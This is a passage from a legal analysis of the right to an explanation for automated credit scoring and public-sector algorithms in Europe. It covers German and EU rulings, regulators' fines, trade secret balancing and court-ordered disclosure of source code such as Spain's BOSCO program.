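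The new section goes further than the GDPR on *Aussagekraft*, or what a score signifies. LG Bayreuth had rejected the idea, saying that a probability is a probability and that interpreting it was up to the agency's customers. The court dismissed it too quickly, because an applicant who scores 87% may think she has done well and needs to know that most people score higher.

In its reasons, the committee recommends comparing a person's score with the scores of other parts of the population. It also suggests giving a Gini coefficient, which measures how well a model ranks people who pay above people who do not. It is 0 if the model does no better than chance and 1 if it ranks everyone correctly. With a coefficient of 0.6, a randomly chosen person who pays has an 80% chance of scoring higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. The coefficient is useful to an expert, but it is the same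 for everyone the model rates, and the section is about what one specific score means. Comparing that score with other people's scores explains it better.

The committee expected the duty to cost almost nothing. It assumed that about twelve firms would be affected and estimated their total extra costs at €131,000 once and €176,000 a year. The estimate covered only keeping the information for a year, as the section requires, because firms had said that they already answered such requests. Six months later the Federal Court found that SCHUFA's answers from 2023 fell short, so writing better ones will presumably add to the cost. Because firms have to keep the information for only a year, an applicant who asks fourteen months after a refusal may find that the agency has deleted what it would need to explain the decision.

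According to the reading the Datenschutzkonferenz adopted on 26 November 2026, the list in section 37a covers only automated decisions. Where the section applies, an affected person can presumably rely on it alongside the GDPR, because a German safeguard cannot reduce a right that EU law gives her. She could then use the GDPR to ask how the agency rated each type of data, and section 37a to ask what her score means.

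### What regulators and Dutch courts have enforced

In May 2023, Berlin's data protection commissioner fined a bank €300,000 for failing to explain why its software had refused a customer a credit card. The customer had applied online and had a high regular income and a good credit score. When he asked why he had been refused, the bank described its scoring in general terms but would not tell him why it considered him a poor risk. The commissioner held that the bank should have given him the data, factors and criteria behind the refusal in his case. The commissioner reduced the fine because the bank admitted the breach and changed its procedures.

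Hamburg's commissioner fined a financial company about €492,000 in September 2025 for much the same failure. The company's software had refused credit cards to several customers with good credit standing, and the company did not answer them properly when they asked why.

In both cities the applicants had good credit and could see that their refusals were odd. Someone with a few old debts on her file may have been refused just as wrongly, but she has less reason to suspect it and is probably less likely to complain.

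The Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB) reported on 8 October 2026 in *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The case began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerned events between 2018 and 2022. Uber's system automatically suspended drivers' accounts when it suspected fraud or when customers' ratings were too low, and it closed accounts permanently if the ratings stayed low. Drivers lost their income from Uber while they were locked out. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed against the fine.

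The authority fined Uber for making prohibited automated decisions as well as for telling drivers too little about them. The EDPB gives no separate figure for either, so the sum does not show the penalty for a poor explanation alone. The finding on information also concerned Article 13, which covers what a firm must tell people in advance. The much smaller German fines are better evidence of what a firm is likely to pay for an unexplained refusal.

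On 4 April 2023 the Amsterdam appeal court ruled on claims for explanations brought by drivers from Britain and Portugal against Uber and its rival Ola. Uber had closed some of the drivers' accounts on suspicion of fraud. It said that employees had reviewed the decisions, but the court considered their part little more than symbolic. The court ordered Uber to explain these decisions and how its system assigned rides and set fares. Ola had to explain how it used its "fraud probability scores" and the earnings profiles it kept on drivers. The companies had to give the main criteria and their role in the decisions, so that a driver could check whether the processing was correct and lawful, but they did not have to publish their algorithms.

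In October 2023, after the drivers had won their case, the Amsterdam district court found that Uber had still not properly explained its decisions to dismiss two of them. It held Uber liable for €584,000 in penalties, which had built up at €4,000 a day. CK had no such penalty to rely on in 2019. A daily penalty gives a firm a reason to comply, but a court must still decide whether the firm's explanation is good enough.

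### How far each ruling and law goes

The table sorts the rulings and the German statute by the levels of disclosure from the first section. It omits the lowest level, that a firm used a model, because every duty to explain includes it. It also omits the highest, the parameters and training data, because none of these courts or authorities has ordered a firm to give them to an affected person.

| Ruling or law | Data used | Factors ranked or weighted | What would have changed the result | Full formula or source code |
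|---|---|---|---|---|
| German Federal Court, 2014 (old law) | Yes | No | No | No |
| Vienna court's expert | Yes | Yes, with the value given to CK for each factor | Not listed, but she could calculate it | Yes |
| Amsterdam appeal court, 2023 | Yes | Main criteria and their role | No | No |
| Berlin's fine, 2023 | Yes | Factors and criteria behind the refusal | No | No |
| Court of Justice, 2025 | Yes | How the firm used the data | One acceptable method | Not required, and not enough alone |
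| LG Bayreuth, 2025 | Yes | Only through the effect on her own score | The score without each fact | No |
| Dresden appeal court, 2025 (set aside) | Already in SCHUFA's letter | Weights of the strongest criteria | No | No |
| German Federal Court, 2026 | Yes | How SCHUFA rated each type of data, and the weights between types | No, but SCHUFA must explain puzzling differences | No |
| Section 37a(4), since November 2026 | Yes | Weights of the strongest criteria | No | No |

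The largest change since 2014 concerns the weights, which the German Federal Court allowed agencies to keep secret that year. The full formula has remained secret throughout. Only the Viennese expert called for its disclosure, and the Court of Justice did not adopt the expert's view.

Two of the newer EU laws leave unclear how much detail an explanation must contain. The Consumer Credit Directive requires a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing, and Article 86 of the AI Act requires an explanation of the "main elements of the decision". Courts could read either requirement as calling for a list of factors or for something close to weights.

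### Two replies to one applicant

Suppose the invented applicant applies for a loan of €3,000 at a bank that calculates its own scores. She has one unpaid debt and two house moves, scores 87%, and needs 95%. She asks why the bank refused her. The first reply is inadequate:

> We calculated your score using a recognised statistical method. It uses your payment history and other information about your circumstances, which we weighted equally. Your score was 87%, which is a good result. We cannot tell you more because our method is a trade secret.

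This is close to what CK received. The bank does not tell the applicant which facts it used, so she cannot correct them. "Weighted equally" is untrue on any ordinary reading, since one debt counts as much as five moves. The bank also calls the score good without explaining why it refused her, which is the kind of contradiction the Court of Justice told Dun & Bradstreet to clear up. A general reference to trade secrecy does not excuse any of this.

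The second reply is adequate:

> Our computer refused your application because your score, its estimate of the chance that you would repay the loan, was 87%. We require at least 95%, and most of our applicants reach it. Of every 100 past customers with details like yours, about 87 repaid. We used two facts about you: one unpaid debt of €240, which a phone company reported in March 2025, and two changes of address in the last five years. The debt counted more, because one unpaid debt lowers a score as much as five changes of address. Without the debt, your score would have been about 97% and we would have approved the loan. Removing only the changes of address would have raised it to about 92%, which is still too low. If the debt is not yours, or you have paid it, please write to us. You can also tell us why you disagree with the decision, and an employee will look at it again. We have not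 passed your score to anyone.

The letter contains no equation and takes about a minute to read. From it, the applicant learns what information the bank used, how the bank used it and what would have made a difference, and she can see that she should start with the debt. That covers what the Court of Justice required. The comparison between debts and moves gives her the weights that the German Federal Court wanted, and the sentences about other customers and recipients cover the remaining items in section 37a.

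A credit agency could write most of this letter, but not the sentence about the 95% cut-off. A bank with a more complex model could not give a single figure for how much a debt counts relative to a move, so it would have to describe their effect in her own case.

In Germany, the second reply would also give the applicant a legal argument, because she would learn from it, but not from the first, that the bank counted how often she had moved. Section 37a bars the use of address data in scoring, and she could ask whether that includes counting her moves. LG Bayreuth, ruling before the section took effect, was unsure whether "address data" covers the number of past addresses.

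## Deciding a claim that the explanation would reveal a trade secret

In the adequate letter in the previous section, the bank tells the hypothetical applicant that one unpaid debt lowers a score as much as five changes of address. A bank might refuse to tell her this because a competitor could use the information. Dun & Bradstreet took a similar position with CK.

In February 2025, the Court of Justice ruled that if a controller thinks an explanation would contain trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the allegedly protected information to the competent supervisory authority or court. That authority or court, rather than the controller, then weighs the interests on both sides and decides how much the affected person receives.

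### From the firm to the authority or the judge

The Court adapted this procedure from its case law on evidence. In *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023), two Swedish companies disagreed about the hours worked on a building site, and one wanted the other's staff register. The Court held that the national judge could look at the personal data first and then release as much of it as the other side needed for effective legal protection. Advocate General Richard de la Tour, who advised the Court on CK's case in September 2024, proposed treating trade secrets the same way, and the judges agreed.

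The decision can allow partial disclosure. *Balancing access and trade secrets in automated credit-scoring* (Antunes, 2025) mentions summaries, redactions and anonymised data as ways to do this.

Supervisory authorities could already demand any information they needed from a firm, and their staff have a duty of professional secrecy that continues after they leave office. The judgment also requires a firm that wants to rely on a trade secret to produce it.

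The Court did not specify whether a firm must approach the authority each time it withholds something or only after someone complains. Mondaq's *CJEU issues judgment on balancing the right of access* predicts further questions about this, and more work for the authorities. Twelve days after the judgment, Austria's data protection authority, the Datenschutzbehörde (2025), wrote to the trade body for financial services. It told firms to give it the information "where applicable" and cited a section of Austrian law on complaint procedures, which suggests that firms can wait for a complaint. Approaching the authority every time would be unworkable for an agency the size of SCHUFA, but waiting for a complaint means that the procedure protects only people who complain.

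In the same letter, the authority warned that it can fine a firm for an inadequate answer or for failing to cooperate with an investigation. It also offered to discuss a code of conduct for credit scoring, which could settle some recurring claims of secrecy without a separate case for each.

### Why Austria's general exclusion could not stand

Section 4(6) of Austria's data protection act ruled out access, "as a rule", where it would compromise a business or trade secret of the controller or a third party. Although "as a rule" left room for exceptions, the Court held that EU law precludes such a provision, because a member state cannot decide in advance the outcome of a balancing exercise that must be carried out case by case.

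National law may restrict the right of access to protect the rights of others, but the restriction must be necessary and proportionate and must leave the essence of the right intact. Under section 4(6), the only test was whether access would harm a secret, not how badly the person needed the information or whether part of it would be enough. The same test would have applied to an applicant who had lost a mortgage because of somebody else's debt and to someone who was merely curious.

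### What a firm has to show

The definition of a trade secret and the requirement of proportionality imply that the firm has to do four things, although the Court did not list them. The firm has to identify what is secret, explain why its secrecy is valuable, show what harm would follow from disclosing it to this person, and explain why a less revealing answer would not be enough. The last step follows from the Court's instruction to choose, wherever possible, a way of communicating that does not infringe other people's rights.

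The table applies these questions to the invented bank. It is an illustration, since no court has ruled on such a list.

| What the bank wants to withhold | Is it secret and valuable? | Harm from telling her | A less revealing answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Her debt and her two moves | No, they are her own data | None | Not needed |
| That the debt counted more than the moves | Hardly, since any lender would guess it | Slight | Not needed |
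| That one debt weighs as much as five moves | Probably | Small from one letter, larger if many people compare theirs | "The debt counted more than both moves together" |
| The 95% cut-off | Possibly, since it reveals how much risk the bank accepts | A rival could court the customers it rejects | "Without the debt, we would have approved the loan" |
| The whole equation | Yes | High | The adequate letter |

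Most of the conflict disappears once the bank has to go through the items separately. Richard de la Tour expected this, arguing that the legislature had already settled most of the conflict because the law does not require a firm to disclose technical material that a layperson cannot understand, such as an algorithm. The law firm Arthur Cox (2025) concluded that a simple explanation may spare a firm from having to show its secrets to an authority.

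This works better for complex models than for simple ones. The Advocate General also thought that an explanation should describe the criteria and their weighting, and in a simple model such as a points table, the weights are nearly the whole formula. Firms whose models are easiest to understand therefore risk revealing the most when they explain a decision well.

According to datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring*, Dun & Bradstreet argued that disclosure would jeopardise its economic interests. This is a general argument, since it could be true of any secret.

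LG Bayreuth and the German Federal Court also rejected general claims of trade secrecy. The editors' headnote to the Bayreuth ruling in the Bavarian legal database Gesetze Bayern (2025) states broadly that agencies' trade secrets do not prevent an explanation of which data affect a score, how, and with what weight. But both rulings are of little help against a firm that makes a specific case for secrecy.

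Another Austrian credit agency made a narrower claim. The Bundesverwaltungsgericht's *TE Bvwg Beschluss 2024/7/1 W108 2230691-1* (2024) records that the agency gave a man a rating of 2.02 and told him that income, payment behaviour and industry mattered most, and that it assumed a higher risk of default for young people. The agency evidently did not regard that assumption as a secret, although an applicant might well want to contest it. It withheld only further details of the weighting, above all the exact calculation. An authority could weigh that claim, but the agency would still have to show what harm disclosing the details could do.

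### How courts keep a secret while examining it

Article 9 of the trade secrets directive lets a judge classify information as confidential on a reasoned application. The parties, lawyers, witnesses and experts may not then use or disclose it, even after the case ends. The judge can also restrict the documents and hearings to a "confidentiality circle", which must include at least one individual from each party and the parties' lawyers. Everyone else can be given a redacted judgment. The duty of confidentiality ends if a court rules in a final decision that the information was not a trade secret, or if the information becomes generally known.

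Article 9 covers lawsuits about the theft or misuse of trade secrets, for example against an employee who takes a scoring formula to a competitor. A claim for an explanation is a different kind of case, so a court needs another legal basis for confidentiality measures. In Germany, section 273a of the Code of Civil Procedure has provided one since April 2025 by letting judges in ordinary civil cases apply the confidentiality rules of the German trade secrets act.

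German administrative courts have an older procedure, under section 99 of their procedural code, for files that an authority refuses to produce. A special panel of judges examines the file without showing it to the parties. If the panel agrees that the file must stay secret, the judges who decide the case do not see it either. This is a problem in a dispute about an explanation, because those judges may have to decide whether the firm's account is adequate without seeing the model.

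In trade secret cases, Austria's unfair competition act also allows a court to limit disclosure of the secret to an expert it appoints, who then gives the parties a summary that leaves the secret out.

### Answering what one cannot see

Article 47 of the EU Charter of Fundamental Rights guarantees a fair hearing, which normally means that each side can read and answer what the other side gives the judge. Confidential review restricts this, a problem the Viennese court raised when it referred CK's case. If only the judge sees the material, CK cannot check whether the firm's account is accurate and may be unable to contest the decision.

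*Norra Stockholm Bygg* offers limited help here because the staff register in that case was evidence of hours worked. In a case about an explanation, the secret may itself be what the claimant is suing for. If the judge shows it to her so that she can argue about it, she already has what she wants, but otherwise the judge has to decide after hearing only the firm on its contents.

Suppose the invented bank privately shows a judge its equation and a calculation with three unpaid debts. The arithmetic is correct, and the judge sees nothing wrong. Only the applicant knows that two of the debts belong to someone else with the same name. She could point out the error if she saw the list of debts, and the bank cannot keep it from her because she has a separate right to her own data. The judge should therefore decide what data she receives before looking at anything in private.

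An expert is more likely than the judge or the applicant to find an error in the method. The expert in CK's case wanted at least 25 comparable profiles, which can be used to test whether the rule treats similar people alike. But hiring an expert is expensive for a dispute that began with a contract for €10 a month. A supervisory authority can do the same work without charging CK, if it has the staff.

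A confidentiality circle that includes the applicant would answer the objection more directly. She would see the equation but could not pass it on. That seems tolerable for one claimant, because a firm fears that the formula will spread, and CK herself was not going to compete with the agency. With thousands of claimants, it would be hard to find out who had leaked it. Admitting only her lawyer would reduce that risk, but he could not discuss everything he learned with her.

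The Court of Justice has faced a similar problem in public procurement, where losing bidders want to read the winner's offer. In *Varec* (2008), it held that a review body may withhold business secrets from a party but must be able to see them itself. In *Antea Polska* (2022), it required the contracting authority to give the losing bidder the essential content in neutral form, as far as confidentiality allowed. By analogy, CK should get a summary full enough to let her respond.

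How well these replies work depends on what the applicant is disputing. An expert can check whether the bank described its model correctly without telling her the equation. But only she can object that her house moves should not have counted against her, perhaps because her employer kept transferring her, and to do so she has to know that they counted and roughly how much. A sensible balance would therefore be to give her whatever she needs to contest the decision, and to show only the expert what is needed just to verify it.

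### Copying and gaming

Firms say that disclosure would let rivals copy the model and let applicants game it by changing the factors it measures without becoming more likely to pay. Basic Thinking's *Score-Simulator* (2022) reports that SCHUFA had named the factors behind its score but kept the formula secret, officially to prevent such manipulation.

The score that SCHUFA introduced in March 2026 can be used to test both claims, because anyone can look up its criteria and points. Biallo (2026) describes how people gain or lose points on each of twelve criteria, and Fiedler (2026) says in *Neuer SCHUFA-Score* that they can calculate the result themselves. The criteria include the age of a person's oldest credit card and oldest bank contract, as well as missed payments. Logan, in *SCHUFA score will be simplified and available online from 2026*, adds that an online account shows how taking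 out an instalment loan or cancelling a credit card might affect the score. SCHUFA would probably not have built such a tool if gaming were still its main fear.

A rival can now quickly copy the points table, but not the data, which SCHUFA gets from more than 10,000 companies. This supports LG Bayreuth's view that an agency's strength lies largely in its data. It is weaker evidence about a smaller agency, which may depend more on its formula because it has fewer records. It is also weaker evidence about an agency that has to disclose an existing model, because SCHUFA designed its new score knowing that it would publish it and so had a chance to prepare.

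The business figures do not yet show whether publishing the score has harmed SCHUFA's business. SCHUFA (2026) reported group revenue of €304 million for 2025, but that was before the launch. Any loss of business customers to imitators would appear in later accounts, if at all. SCHUFA also counted more than 900,000 new users of its own service and its bonify platform by 20 April 2026, which shows that people were curious about their scores. The industry newsletter BIIA reported that SCHUFA had postponed the public launch because few banks and companies had converted their processes to the new score. Such delays are normal when many firms have to change their software, so the postponement is weak evidence that lenders distrust a published score.

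Whether applicants can game a model depends on who supplies the data. In the invented model, the applicant would not get the loan by hiding both house moves. Hiding the debt would get her the loan, but she can't hide it because the phone company reports it. No one can backdate a credit card either. Paying off a debt to improve a score is not gaming, because lenders want applicants to pay their debts.

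People can, however, change their habits. In complaints that consumer advice centres recorded between March and May 2026, vzbv found people who felt forced to plan contracts around their score. One regularly compared prices and complained of losing points for switching providers. Someone who keeps an expensive old bank account to protect her score is no more likely to repay a loan, and if many people do this, the age of an account will predict less. So the firms' concern has some basis. But the complaints were a selection of striking cases, and vzbv says they cannot show how common the behaviour is.

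The federation had predicted such behaviour in vzbv's *Faires und transparentes Bonitäts-Scoring gesetzlich verankern* (2024), arguing that people would shop elsewhere or hide hobbies on social media if they knew or suspected that their shopping or hobbies affected their scores. It concluded that the law should ban such data from scoring. A ban is a better answer than secrecy, because people also adapt to rules they only guess at, and may then give up things that never counted against them.

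It will take longer to establish whether the published score has become less accurate. Nine months is too short to see how most borrowers accepted under it will repay, and no public figures yet compare its predictions with those of the old model. The German government is funding a research project until the end of 2026 on what an open credit scoring system would require, according to the Bundesregierung's *Auskunfteien und ihre Folgen für Verbraucherinnen und Verbraucher* (2026).

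The argument about gaming is stronger for fraud checks. The digital industry association Bitkom (2026) objected to a complete ban on using age and sex in scoring because inconsistencies in such details can expose someone using a stolen identity. Bitkom was defending the use of the data rather than secrecy about the method, but if a firm explained exactly which inconsistencies trigger an alarm, fraudsters could avoid them. Whoever weighs the competing interests could reasonably protect those rules and still have the firm tell an honest customer which of her details did not match.

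### The industry's complaint of unequal treatment

In June 2024, the credit agency CRIF (2024) set out the industry's case in comments on a government bill that did not become law. The bill would have let firms refuse a person access to information when their interest in secrecy outweighed the person's interest in it. A second provision would have withdrawn this defence from firms that make or use certain scores. CRIF saw this as unequal treatment, arguing that a trade secret deserves just as much protection when someone uses it to process personal data.

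vzbv defended the second provision because it thought nothing justified putting secrecy above transparency in automated decisions. There is a good reason to expect more openness from firms whose scores can cost people a loan or a phone contract. But CRIF's objection gained some force from the later ruling against Austria. If a state may not decide in advance that secrecy normally prevails, it is hard to see why it could decide in advance that secrecy never does. A rule that withdrew the defence from one industry altogether would have the same defect as section 4(6), in the opposite direction.

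CRIF went further and argued that a firm decides for itself what its trade secrets are, and that even making refusal depend on weighing the interests involved would breach the GDPR. Eight months later, in the judgment CRIF had asked parliament to wait for, the Court of Justice rejected that position and required the interests to be weighed.

CRIF's complaint about changing expectations is fairer. It pointed out that Hesse's data protection commissioner had accepted SCHUFA's answer in the case that led to the 2023 ruling, so agencies had reason to think their replies were lawful. This is a good argument against heavy fines for old replies, but it doesn't justify continuing to send them.

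### Who has carried out the weighing

As of early December 2026, no court or supervisory authority appears to have published a decision that examines a secret scoring model and determines, item by item, what the affected person should receive. The cases since February 2025 have ended before that stage. LG Bayreuth and the German Federal Court dealt with pleas too general to require examining the model. OLG Nürnberg found no automated decision to explain, and Austria's Supreme Administrative Court, the VwGH (2026), requires a court to establish that there was one first, so neither weighed secrecy against the right to an explanation.

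The incentives also make a test case less likely. A firm that makes a vague claim of secrecy tends to lose without showing its formula, while a firm that makes a specific claim has probably worked out what it can safely disclose and may prefer to disclose it. No court has yet ruled on how precise a weight can be before it is protected. The Dresden appeal court could be the first, if it finds that SCHUFA's scores decided any of the four cases and SCHUFA makes a specific claim of secrecy. SCHUFA would then have to explain why a rival would still want the formula of a model it has since replaced with a published one.

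## Deciding requests for the source code of public systems

Credit agencies have so far kept their full formulas secret, but courts have made governments reveal more. On 11 September 2025, Spain's Supreme Court ordered the state to hand over the source code of BOSCO, the program that determines who gets a discount on their electricity bill. The state must give the code to Civio, a non-profit in Madrid that monitors public bodies. The Tribunal Supremo's *Sentencia núm. 1119/2025* (2025) is based mainly on Spain's constitution and transparency act, and the GDPR plays only a minor part. The judges noted that the GDPR's duty to explain the logic of a decision is not the same as a duty to hand over source code, although it does not rule that out.

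### Why the state owes more than a firm

Unlike a bank, which may choose its own lending criteria within the law, a ministry has to apply the rules that parliament and government have made, and people need a way to check that it did. Several kinds of law provide one, and they differ from the GDPR in who can use them and for what.

| Legal ground | Who can use it | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The affected person, after an automated decision | Understanding and contesting a decision about herself |
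| Duty to give reasons | The person an official decision concerns | Learning which rules and facts the authority applied, so that she can appeal |
| Freedom-of-information law | In Spain, anyone, without giving a reason | Checking how a public body works |
| Constitutional and human rights review | Depends on the country; sometimes campaign groups | Stopping or limiting a system that lacks safeguards, even if nobody has proved a mistake |

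Because Civio relied on freedom-of-information law, it did not have to show that BOSCO had refused it anything. A similar requirement has held up most claims against credit agencies. Civio could also ask about the whole program, whereas an applicant who relies on the GDPR can ask only about her own case.

A public body also usually has less to lose from disclosure. The Spanish court reasoned that copyright exists to reward authors and let them recover their investment. That purpose applies much less when a ministry writes a program to carry out a public task and has no competitors. But governments have other reasons for secrecy, such as computer security and the fear of fraud, and some buy their software from firms that have competitors.

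### A red flag without reasons

The discount, called the *bono social*, is 35% for vulnerable consumers and 50% for those in the greatest need. An applicant's electricity company enters her details in BOSCO, which checks whether she meets the conditions and shows a green or a red flag. The company must follow the result. Neither the company nor the applicant learns why the flag is red, except when BOSCO could not complete the check.

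She can complain to the consumer services but would not normally sue the ministry, because the flag is only a step towards a private company's decision about a bill, as the jurist Susana de la Sierra explains in El Derecho's *El caso BOSCO ante la Sala Tercera del Tribunal Supremo*. Spain's data protection authority classified BOSCO's results as automated decisions under Article 22 of the GDPR, but only in November 2024, six years after Civio's request.

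Civio began investigating because rejected applicants complained to it. One was a retired widow who qualified regardless of her income, but BOSCO rejected her automatically, according to *The social value of the freedom to study source code* (2026), an article by FSFE, a European group that campaigns for free software. Civio also told the court that the program had asked large families for a form of consent that the rules did not require.

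The number of households affected is uncertain. FSFE reports that close to 1.5 million of an estimated 4.5 million eligible households were approved after everyone had to reapply by the end of 2018. Civio's *Being ruled through secret source code or algorithms should never be allowed* (2019) gives 1.1 million out of 5.5 million. By either count, most eligible households went without, which Civio blamed on the complicated application process and the lack of information about rejections as well as on the software. Neither source's figures measure how many people BOSCO wrongly refused.

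In September 2018, Civio asked the ministry for BOSCO's technical specification, test results, source code and any other documents that would show how it worked. The ministry did not answer. Spain's transparency council then ordered it to release everything except the code, which the council thought was protected by intellectual property law. Civio received a functional analysis, which describes what the program is meant to do, and test cases, which show how it should treat different kinds of applicant.

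Two lower courts thought this was enough. The Supreme Court disagreed, because no one can check exactly whether the code matches the law from a ministry's description of its program. The court also relied on the duty to give reasons. In an automated decision, the reasons are in the parameters that the programmers wrote into the code, and refused households received no other reasons from BOSCO. The court added that the computer repeats any mistake in such a program for everyone in the same position.

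### Intellectual property and security

Civio had argued that BOSCO was in effect an official text, like a regulation, and so had no copyright protection. The court rejected this and treated the program as the state's intellectual property. But it held that a mere risk of unauthorised use does not justify refusing access. The ministry could reduce that risk by forbidding Civio to pass on the code or use it for other purposes, or by imposing a duty of confidentiality.

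The order contains no such conditions. A strict duty of confidentiality would defeat much of the order's purpose, because Civio could hardly report an error convincingly without describing the code that caused it. A ban on reusing the program would protect the copyright while still letting Civio describe the code.

The government's objections about security were more serious. Its technical experts warned that attackers could study the code for unknown weaknesses and use them to reach connected databases, which hold tax records and show whether someone has a disability or has suffered gender-based violence. Civio's *The Spanish National Court again rejects opening the source code* (2024) mentions another warning from the government's report, that intruders might use the ministry's computers to mine cryptocurrency. The National Cryptologic Centre stated in a report that disclosing source code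 makes any application's weaknesses more severe.

The Supreme Court rejected the government's argument because the risk it cited comes with any source code. If that risk were enough for a refusal, nobody could obtain source code under the transparency act. The government had to show what was particularly dangerous about disclosing this program, and the court thought it had not done so. The code contains no applicants' data, and Spain had already published the code of Radar COVID, its contact-tracing app, without treating the general risk as an obstacle.

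The court also thought that openness might improve security, since officials would take more care and outsiders could find weaknesses early. This is less convincing, because it depends on someone competent choosing to examine the code. The main argument doesn't depend on this point, and still allows a government to refuse a request when it can identify a specific danger.

### Winning the code and getting it

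The ministry had still not delivered the code by the end of 2025, according to Civio's *Management Report 2025*, which lists enforcing the judgment as a goal for 2026. Civio has published its case files, including the functional analysis and the test cases, in *Towards transparency of automated decisions*, but the files listed there do not include the source code. Nobody outside the government can therefore say yet whether BOSCO contains errors beyond those Civio found without the code.

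The delay is not unusual in Spain. Civio counted 324 cases between 2015 and March 2025 in which central government had not complied with transparency rulings, and 942 at regional and local level. The Spanish judgment set no deadline and no daily penalty like the one Uber faced in Amsterdam.

Delay also makes the code less useful. Civio asked in 2018 for the version then in operation. If the ministry eventually supplies a later version, Civio can check how BOSCO treats people now but may not be able to find out why BOSCO refused someone seven years earlier.

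The Spanish ruling does not bind courts elsewhere, and some have decided differently. FSFE describes a Dutch case in which parliament refused a volunteer's request for the code of an app that shows its debates. Much of the Spanish reasoning would not have helped him, because the app does not decide whether anyone receives a benefit.

### When a supplier claims the secret

Spain's government owned BOSCO. Italian courts had to deal with software that private firms had supplied to a ministry.

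For the 2016/17 school year, Italy's education ministry used a program to transfer teachers between schools. When the teachers' union Gilda asked to see it, the ministry offered a description but withheld the code, citing intellectual property. In March 2017, the regional administrative court in Rome ordered the ministry to provide the code. Experts working for the union reported that the program was confused and redundant, and that part of it was in COBOL, a programming language from around 1960. Messy code makes mistaken transfers more likely and harder to find, though it does not prove that a particular teacher went to the wrong school.

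In judgment 2270 of 8 April 2019, the Council of State, Italy's highest administrative court, ruled for teachers hired under a 2015 recruitment plan. They had complained that a program sent them far from home while lower-ranked colleagues got better posts. The court regarded the algorithm as a legal rule in mathematical form, so teachers and judges had to be able to find out who had designed it, which data it used, what priorities it followed and how it reached a result.

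In judgment 8472 of 13 December, the court rejected the suppliers' claim to secrecy. It reasoned that a firm that provides a tool for exercising public power accepts the transparency that comes with that power. The court held the posting procedure invalid because nobody could understand how the program had assigned the posts. It cited the GDPR in support, but its main ground was that public administration must be transparent.

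This reasoning is fair to a firm that knows the rule when it signs the contract, but less fair to one that sold a standard product years earlier and also sells it to private customers. Governments can avoid the problem by including a right to disclose the code in the purchase contract, although some suppliers may then charge more or decline to bid. A credit agency has made no such agreement with the state, so an authority or court still has to weigh its secrets case by case.

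### Stopping a system without opening it

Dutch public bodies used SyRI (*Systeem Risico Indicatie*) to link data about people's work, taxes, benefits, housing and debts and flag those who might be committing fraud. The government would not publish the risk model or its indicators because it feared that people would adapt their behaviour. Human rights groups and others sued, and The Hague District Court ruled on 5 February 2020 that the legislation behind SyRI violated the right to private life in Article 8 of the European Convention on Human Rights.

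The claimants suspected that SyRI used a self-learning model, while the state maintained that it did not. The court could not tell who was right, because the state had not given it enough information about the model. The court held that the legislation was too opaque and had too few safeguards for such a serious intrusion, and declared it non-binding. But it did not order the state to publish the model. The government did not appeal and stopped using SyRI.

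This was better than an explanation for people SyRI might have flagged in future. It did less for people officials had already investigated, who still did not know what had made them look suspicious.

Under France's Digital Republic Law of 2016 and a decree of 2017, an authority that used an algorithm to make a decision about someone had to tell that person, on request, which parameters it had applied to their case and, where relevant, the weights. In June 2018, France's Constitutional Council accepted a law that allowed more decisions without human involvement, but only if the authority controls the algorithm well enough to explain to the person, in detail and in intelligible form, how it worked in their case.

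As a result of that decision, an authority may not base a decision solely on an algorithm that can revise its own rules without the authority's control and approval. If the authority cannot disclose how an algorithm works without endangering, say, national defence or public security, it may not decide by that algorithm alone, so secrecy limits its use of the algorithm without reducing what the affected person may learn.

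The Council allowed more secrecy in university admissions. Students apply through a national platform, Parcoursup, and many universities used their own algorithms to help rank them. The student union UNEF wanted to see these algorithms, but the law gave only applicants a right to learn the criteria, and only after the university had made a decision about them. On 3 April 2020, the Council upheld this restriction to protect the confidentiality of the teachers' deliberations. It required each university to publish its criteria after the admissions round and to say how far it had used algorithms, but not to publish the algorithms.

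These rulings are consistent if the amount of disclosure depends on how much the computer decides. The French universities' committees still had to assess applicants, while BOSCO's flag determined the outcome. The distinction is reasonable only if the committees depart from the computer's ranking in practice, and a list of criteria does not show whether they do.

### Consent to an unknown method

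Italy's Court of Cassation, its highest civil court, also demanded openness about a private system. An association called Mevaluate planned an online platform that would calculate "reputation ratings" from documents its users uploaded. Italy's data protection authority banned it in November 2016, but a court in Rome partly lifted the ban because members would agree to take part.

The Court of Cassation set that judgment aside on 25 May 2021. It held that people cannot validly consent to a rating if they do not know and cannot find out how the algorithm works and what elements it uses. The court relied on Italian data protection law from before the GDPR rather than on any duty of the state.

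In October 2023, the same court explained that members do not need to see or understand the mathematics, and that an unambiguous and detailed description in ordinary language is enough. The Court of Justice took a similar view of formulas in CK's case. The Mevaluate rulings affect credit agencies less, though, because the agencies usually rely on grounds other than consent.

### What source code explains

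The Spanish and Italian courts were dealing with programs that apply rules written by people. For such a program, the code explains almost everything. Suppose the law grants a discount to households below an income limit, and also to pensioners on the minimum pension whatever their income. An invented program contains these two instructions:

1. If the household's income is above the limit, show a red flag and stop.
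2. If the applicant receives the minimum pension, show a green flag and stop.

A pensioner whose household income is above the limit gets a red flag, because the computer stops before it reaches the second instruction. Reversing the two instructions corrects the mistake. A functional analysis could list both rules accurately without revealing the error, and test cases would miss it if none of them involved such a pensioner. A programmer reading the code could find it without seeing anyone's file, and could say exactly which applicants it affects. No one has shown that this is what went wrong in BOSCO, but Civio wants to look for this kind of error.

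The code does not reveal errors in the data, such as a wrong income in the tax office's records. The GDPR is more useful to an applicant than freedom-of-information law for finding these errors.

With a trained model, the code explains much less. The invented credit model from the first section could run on code with this line at its centre:

z = a + b × (unpaid debts on file) + c × (house moves in the last five years)

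The computer reads a, b and c from a separate parameter file. If b were +1.5 instead of −1.5, the same code would raise an applicant's score for each debt, and the applicant with one debt and two moves would score more than 99% instead of 87%. Someone who has only the code can see that the model uses debts and moves, but not whether they help or harm the applicant.

Here the three missing numbers would complete the explanation. When a model has millions of parameters, even an expert who has all of them usually cannot tell from them why someone was refused. The expert has to run the model on many different cases and compare the results.

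Journalists from Lighthouse Reports and *WIRED* tested a model that Rotterdam had used to select welfare recipients for investigation. The model combined 500 decision trees and used 315 characteristics. Because the journalists had obtained the trained model itself, they could change one characteristic at a time and see how the risk score changed. They reported in 2023 that being a woman, having children or speaking poor Dutch could raise a person's score. The training code alone would not have shown this, because the model had learned these patterns from past cases.

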